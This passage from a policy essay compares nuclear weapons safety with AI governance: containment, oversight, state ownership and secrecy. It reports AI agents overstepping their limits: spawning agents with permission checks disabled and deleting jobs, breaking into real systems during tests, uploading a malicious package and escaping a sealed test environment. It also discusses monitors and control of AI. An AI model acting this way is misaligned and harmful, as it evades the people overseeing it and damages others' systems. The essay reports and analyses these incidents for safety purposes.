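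These protections are meant to prevent theft, chiefly by criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies who have taken over one employee's account. Anthropic excludes nation-states and "sophisticated insiders" from their scope, and it counts anyone with standing access to the systems that process weights as such an insider. In missile silos, by contrast, the two-person rule was meant for people with standing access. Anthropic does think the industry should go further. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

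Requiring a second person to approve access to a model's weights does very little to protect against loss of control, because a model that is already running doesn't need that access. At that point, the important question is who gives the model permission to act. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and the company found out from the damage. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

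In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose controls for this kind of use inside a developer. They worry that a model could secretly pursue its own goals while helping to build its successors. They would give staff different levels of access according to need, and have one body supervise decisions about internal use and another enforce the rules day to day. These controls are closer to the nuclear two-person rule than a signature on the weights is, provided the second person is human, since the agent in the British test supplied its own second person.

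| Measure already in use | Theft | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second employee approves access to weights | Yes, mostly by outsiders | No | Very little |
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes | No | Partly, if a model tries to copy itself out |
| Filters on dangerous requests and answers | No | Yes | Very little |
| Invitation-only access to Mythos 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Monitor that halts attempts to escape a test | No | Partly | Yes, during tests |

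### Outside reviewers

Of the nuclear safety methods, independent review should be the easiest to apply to AI because it doesn't depend on the physics of weapons. Outsiders have already found problems. In early 2026, a researcher from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. An outside tip revealed that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use.

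The reviewers' standing is less secure. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within its own governance structure, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. That is more than Sandia's assessors had at the start, but the company still selects the reviewers, and the change doesn't let reviewers stop a release. These limits probably matter, because in the nuclear program the AEC's member could write minority opinions for years without getting a weapon fixed.

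Stevens also wanted assessors who knew the underlying science. Much of that science does not yet exist for AI, so even a well-placed reviewer may be able only to identify a gap in the developer's argument.

### Sharing safety with a rival

If only one country's developers use a safeguard, everyone is still exposed to the risk from developers elsewhere. In 2024, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined the nuclear version of this problem by studying American attempts to share safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, Ding explains why some attempts worked and others failed by technical complexity and trust. Sharing a complex device takes close technical cooperation, and each side risks exposing secrets about its own weapons, so the two sides need a good deal of trust.

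Early PALs were simple. The strategist Thomas Schelling remarked that once you had the concept, a 12-year-old could grasp the mechanics within minutes. Yet according to Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, Chinese scientists asked for help with older PALs in the early 1990s and never got it. American officials were unsure how to discuss the subject without revealing something about their current weapons. Ding partly blames the lack of earlier contact between the two countries' scientists, and a Sandia scientist recalled that the Chinese had confused PALs with a different technology. Complexity alone cannot explain the refusal, and politics after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 probably played a large part.

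The two countries did cooperate on simpler matters. American and Chinese laboratories began an exchange program in 1994. They held workshops on guarding nuclear material in 1997 and 1998, and built a demonstration storage site in Beijing with American cameras, metal detectors and encrypted locks. A Chinese institute turned down a joint seismic experiment because the data might have revealed the size of past tests. In 1999 a congressional report accused China of using such exchanges for espionage, and the program ended. Scholars have since discredited many of the report's main claims.

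The exchange with Russia, which ran from 1994 to 2005, got further. American scientists helped the Russians build an automated system to track the location and condition of warheads, with sensors connected to the weapons. The scientists already knew each other from earlier projects. The Americans could save the Russians time by telling them that a particular approach would not work, without describing what the United States had done instead.

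They also developed an information barrier, a device they demonstrated at Los Alamos in 2000. It measured the radiation from a closed container and showed only a yes or no for each preset question, such as whether the plutonium inside was weapons-grade. Inspectors never used it under a treaty. Something similar might let an inspector check a rival's AI model without seeing the weights, but the inspector would need a question as clear as the one about plutonium, and no measurement can yet show whether a model is safe.

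Ding applies the findings to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI." They bear on whether rivals could share such a lock, not on whether it would work. If the lock were as simple as a four-digit code, a developer could publish the idea for everyone to copy. A lock that depended on how a company trains its models or secures its chips would be much harder to share, because explaining it could reveal what the company most wants to protect. American and Chinese AI researchers would benefit from getting to know each other before they need to discuss sharing one.

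### Borrowing the reasoning

The reasoning behind nuclear safety devices might apply to AI even if none of the devices do. Sandia's engineers gave up trying to predict everything a burning weapon could do and relied on a few simple parts that they understood. An AI developer can likewise rely on containment instead of trying to predict everything a model could do. Hatz argues more generally that the analogy can be useful without close similarity, and that it is worth learning why a nuclear method would fail for AI.

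In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was connected by mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on the setup of the environment as a single layer of defense when it needed several, a problem similar to the one engineers found in the bombs at Goldsboro.

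The practices it now asks of outside testers also resemble nuclear weapon safeguards. Testers should block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, and keep access keys outside the test environment, much as a warhead does not store the signal that arms it. Before the real test, they should also have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision. A monitor should end any run that goes beyond the permitted limits.

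This kind of containment is probably the most useful thing AI developers can take from the weapons laboratories, but a barrier that is good enough against heat and stray current may not be good enough against a model that searches it for flaws, a problem Sandia never faced. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A bomb can also serve as a deterrent without ever leaving its barrier, while companies want their models connected to email, code and laboratories, and every connection is another opening to guard.

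## Whether state ownership of advanced AI would reduce or hide accident risk

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are rarely about weapon accidents. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Going by her summaries, none of the 43 is mainly about accidents with nuclear weapons. Ding's study of how the United States tried to share its safety devices comes closest. The works on domestic regulation discuss accidents, but their lessons come from nuclear power stations, airlines and similar industries, which have outside regulators.

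This gap is odd because some people want the national security state to run the most advanced AI, and the American nuclear arsenal is probably the best-documented case of how such an owner handles accidents. The comparison may still mislead, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. But policymakers use these analogies, and leaving out the accidents makes state control look safer than it was.

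State ownership can also mean several things. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take AI away from "oligarchs," as it would a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer replies to such proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every technological revolution brings calls for central control. According to R&D World, President Trump said in June 2026 that his team would look into giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies. Ownership under national security control would change who runs the models and who sees the incident reports, while a public shareholding could leave both unchanged.

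### The case for a government project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that no startup could handle superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build it. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon, as Boeing does, or enter a joint venture with it, but he did not expect outright nationalization.

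He wanted the government to provide "a sane chain of command" because he thought that a chief executive should not control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that employees of AI companies could go rogue without anyone noticing. The Cold War record supports him fairly well on unauthorized use, which screening and two-person control made harder, but less well on accidents. At Damascus the chain of command was clear, but it kept decisions away from the people who knew the missile best. The W69 warhead came off alert after people went around the chain of command, to a senator and then to congressional committees.

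His second reason is theft. A private company probably cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and once a rival has copied a model, the original developer's precautions no longer matter. This is plausible, though secrecy may delay rivals less than he hopes. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime security. Rivals would stay close behind, so a project that left its safety work until the end would have little time for it.

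Aschenbrenner also thinks that competing companies will find it hard to slow down, whereas a single project with a lead over its rivals could use some of that lead to work on safety. This seems to be his most persuasive argument. But the nuclear weapons program had no commercial competitors and was still rushed because of the Soviet Union. The government already describes AI as a race that the country intends to win, on its official website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. A merger would end the race between American companies but not the race with China, and the need for readiness against a foreign enemy was the usual argument against safety devices on nuclear weapons.

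A merger could also remove a useful rivalry between laboratories. In 1990, Congress could question the directors of three weapons laboratories about the W69, whereas a merged AI laboratory would have only one director to question.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges the government's weaknesses. He recalls that officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his fission research, and that an American committee spent months in 1941 ignoring a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. He isn't confident that a government project would handle the dangers of superintelligence competently, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

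### A project with safety built in

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the government could limit the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it took over its development, but takes no side on whether it should. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of mental work.

Her plan centers on a board of civilian technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project's engineers would have to convince the board that a model was safe enough at several points: before training, after the main stage of training, before anyone inside the project used the model for research, and whenever the model got access to more systems or data. Each approval would need a supermajority. If the engineers could not make the case, work would stop. She expects this to happen, because nobody may know how to prove that a very advanced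 model is safe.

This would directly address delayed repair. Under her rule, the uncertainty about the older bombs in the 1970s would have been enough reason to take them off alert.

Her precedents are weaker than her proposal. One is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The Energy Department must answer the board's recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, but mostly for power companies, and presidents don't see power stations as decisive weapons in a race. Even if Congress created a strong AI board by law, it could pass a law to bypass the board in a crisis.

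Hastings-Woodhouse would also give objectors more power than the weapons program did. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause. A designated colleague would carry out the halt and avoid contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Employees could also dispute a decision anonymously, through a representative, before a panel that would have to settle the matter, whereas nobody in the weapons program had to settle a minority opinion. She admits that a spy or saboteur could abuse the power to halt a run, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

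To guard against optimistic briefings, she would separate the people who estimate the risk from the people who manage it. The estimators would give a probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Eisenhower might have benefited from such a second opinion after his 1958 briefing. But she concedes that no established method exists for making these estimates, and experts disagree widely. A low estimate with no data behind it could reassure a president as much as the 1958 briefing reassured Eisenhower.

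### What secrecy would do

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) sets out the main objection to a closed project. He expects whoever first builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to build something more powerful. He guessed that AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it. Meanwhile, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a system with the wrong goals that those decision-makers believe is safe.

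He expects companies and governments to keep the secret together. A company's leaders would have good reason to tell the president early, because a president who already shares the secret will see a later whistleblower as a traitor.

The Cold War record fits his account of optimistic insiders, but in one respect it may be too favorable a precedent. The weapons program was secret, but it employed thousands of people with clearances in two rival departments, and a congressional committee had a legal right to be told about it. Some repairs still took more than a decade. A project in which only a few dozen people knew the facts would have far less internal disagreement.

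Kokotajlo once thought that openness would make things worse by speeding up the race. He changed his mind because he thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and because spies will probably tell the Chinese government what the American public does not know. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He would keep the model weights secure but publish what the best systems can do and the argument for their safety. He would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models under close monitoring, which would be 200 times as many people as an internal team of 50. Their independence might help more than their number, since their careers would not depend on the project.

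*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy affected US decisions about the atomic bomb in the 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed the United States would have a long monopoly on the bomb. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could catch up quickly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. Groves won disputes by telling opponents that they did not know the facts, and Truman adopted his view. Secrecy also misled military planners. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

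These mistakes were about strategy, but withholding information also hampered safety work, as Carl Carlson found when he sought accident data from the armed services. A classified AI project could therefore hide failures from both the public and the engineers who might fix them. Zaidi and Dafoe accept some secrecy, but recommend that policymakers weigh each extension of it carefully and involve technical experts in the main decisions.

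The security argument may also loosen safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI developers use talk of an arms race with China to replace established limits on risk with their own looser ones. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and thought that engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West believe that the United States set its safety limits largely through democratic deliberation, even during the Cold War.

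Carl Walske set the weapons program's safety limits after informal talks with the AEC and its laboratories, and the public had no say. His limits were much stricter than those for the first sealed-pit weapons, so the arms race had not loosened the official standard. But officials kept weapons on alert even though nobody could show that the weapons met the new limits. A state that owned advanced AI might likewise adopt a strict standard and then exempt whichever system it needed most.

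Private developers also propose limits. According to Ackerman's hostile account, Anthropic thinks regulators should block the release of any model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This partly supports the complaint about technologists, although regulators would still make the decision.

### Who would play the part of Sandia or Congress

Sandia could raise objections with the armed forces partly because it built the weapons but did not operate them. AI has a similar division in 2026, with private companies building the models and the military using them. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company that found a dangerous flaw in its model could warn the Pentagon, as Sandia did. But the company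 is also trying to sell to the Pentagon and could lose its business to a competitor, which Sandia never had to worry about.

According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that year creating a voluntary framework for assessing what advanced models can do in cyberspace, and a memorandum on 5 June telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two orders as a turn towards a more "custodial" policy. The memorandum has a classified annex. According to the headline of The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the military must also never let a vendor "pull the plug." An army can reasonably object to a supplier switching off its equipment during a war, but the same rule could make it harder for a developer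 to withdraw a faulty model, as the government withdrew the first W72 warheads at Sandia's urging.

A single government project would put the builders and users of advanced AI under one authority unless its designers kept them apart. For example, the Energy Department could build the systems for the Pentagon to use. The Energy Department already leads the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up research with AI. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that it covers 278 projects. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Sandia host research on verifying AI treaties. But a separate department would not be enough by itself, as Energy Department officials showed when they left Sandia's letters about the W69 unanswered.

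In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It will include the vice president and the treasury secretary. An intelligence chief is a more obvious choice for preventing theft than for preventing accidents.

Independent experts could do some of Sandia's work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She warns that many machine learning specialists know little about catastrophic risk. A government project might also hire most of the people who understand its models, leaving few qualified outsiders to check them.

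Congress would have to rebuild something like its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which it abolished in the 1970s. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a similar body because of the danger from AI systems that do AI research. Its members would have a lot to learn, since Oliphant wrote in September 2026 that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on (*As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*). Members have also depended on AI companies for information. A news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Min describes lawmakers worrying about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which they knew about because Anthropic had announced them.

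Even well-informed members may not act, as Sandia found after its president's testimony in 1980.

### How private developers behaved in 2026

By 9 September 2026 Anthropic had added a fourth incident to the three break-ins it disclosed in July. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, the company blamed the models as well as the misconfigured test environment. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which did not include a separate one that British government testers had reported.

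Anthropic's disclosure was remarkably open by Cold War standards. The public waited 53 years for even a heavily cut version of a Sandia report on Goldsboro. Still, Anthropic investigated its own models and decided what to publish, much as the weapons agencies did. It also had less choice than usual about whether to disclose, because the models had broken into other people's systems and the victims could have spoken up. The Palomares and Thule accidents became public for a similar reason. When a failure stays inside a company, outsiders usually learn of it only if the company tells them.

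The dispute at OpenAI concerned who may talk to outsiders. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

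Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, and the Air Force's reprimands after Damascus probably made repairmen cautious too. The weapons laboratories treated critics better. Robert Peurifoy criticized the stockpile for more than 15 years and became a vice president of Sandia, and the AEC gave Richard Shay a raise after he objected to the Polaris missile.

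The three researchers could at least answer OpenAI in public within weeks. An engineer on a classified project who did the same might lose a security clearance or face prosecution. The law protects government contractors who report that the public faces "a substantial and specific danger", but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that someone worried about an advanced AI could prove the danger was specific enough.

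Companies have also used the security argument to avoid outside checks. In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order with a 90-day review window for new models. R&D World reports that he dropped it hours before the ceremony, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to say it would slow American companies in competing with China. The order he signed in June makes government review before release voluntary and limits it to 30 days. Private owners can therefore argue for readiness as forcefully as generals can, and they also have a commercial reason to do it.

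| | Cold War weapons program | Government AI project, as Hastings-Woodhouse would design it | American AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to hurry | Soviet Union | China | China and other companies |
| Who can stop work | The president or the secretary of defense | The board, the president and, briefly, any technical employee | The company's leaders |
| What an objector can do | File a minority opinion or write to superiors | Take the dispute anonymously to a panel | Complain internally, or resign and speak out |
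| Who hears about a failure | Officials with clearances, and often the public decades later | The board, the auditors and the president | The company, and anyone it tells or harms |

The middle column looks better because it describes a plan, while the other two describe how people behaved. A fairer test is which parts of the plan would last if a president believed China was six months ahead. The board's legal powers might last for a while, but a junior employee's right to stop the work probably wouldn't.

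### Different owners and no agreed count

The US government let companies make parts for nuclear weapons but never let one own a complete weapon, so nobody can say whether a private owner would have had more accidents or repaired its bombs sooner. The government also ran the weapons program from the start, whereas a state AI project would have to take over from companies that already run large systems. A US takeover would still leave Chinese developers outside the government's control.

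AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The W69 stayed on alert for 15½ years after Sandia's first formal warning. A developer that replaced its main model every six months would go through 31 generations in that time. A flaw might disappear with an old model, or each new model might inherit it while a committee was still studying the first one. Even the 13 months between Senator Glenn's visit to Sandia and the removal of the missiles would cover two generations, and the ability to object is much less useful if a response takes that long.

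The harder problem is deciding what to count. Everyone would recognize an accidental nuclear explosion, but there is no agreed measure of loss of control over AI. In Anthropic's four incidents, models attacked real systems that nobody had meant them to attack. Someone could call these losses of control, or ordinary testing errors because staff could presumably have stopped the models once they noticed. Hatz cites a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report, but it would be better if someone else decided. The Defense Department wrote the definition of a nuclear weapon accident, and its count left out the four bombs that ground crews found armed in 1962. A state AI project that defined its own accidents could report none while private companies reported several, and the public could not tell which was safer.
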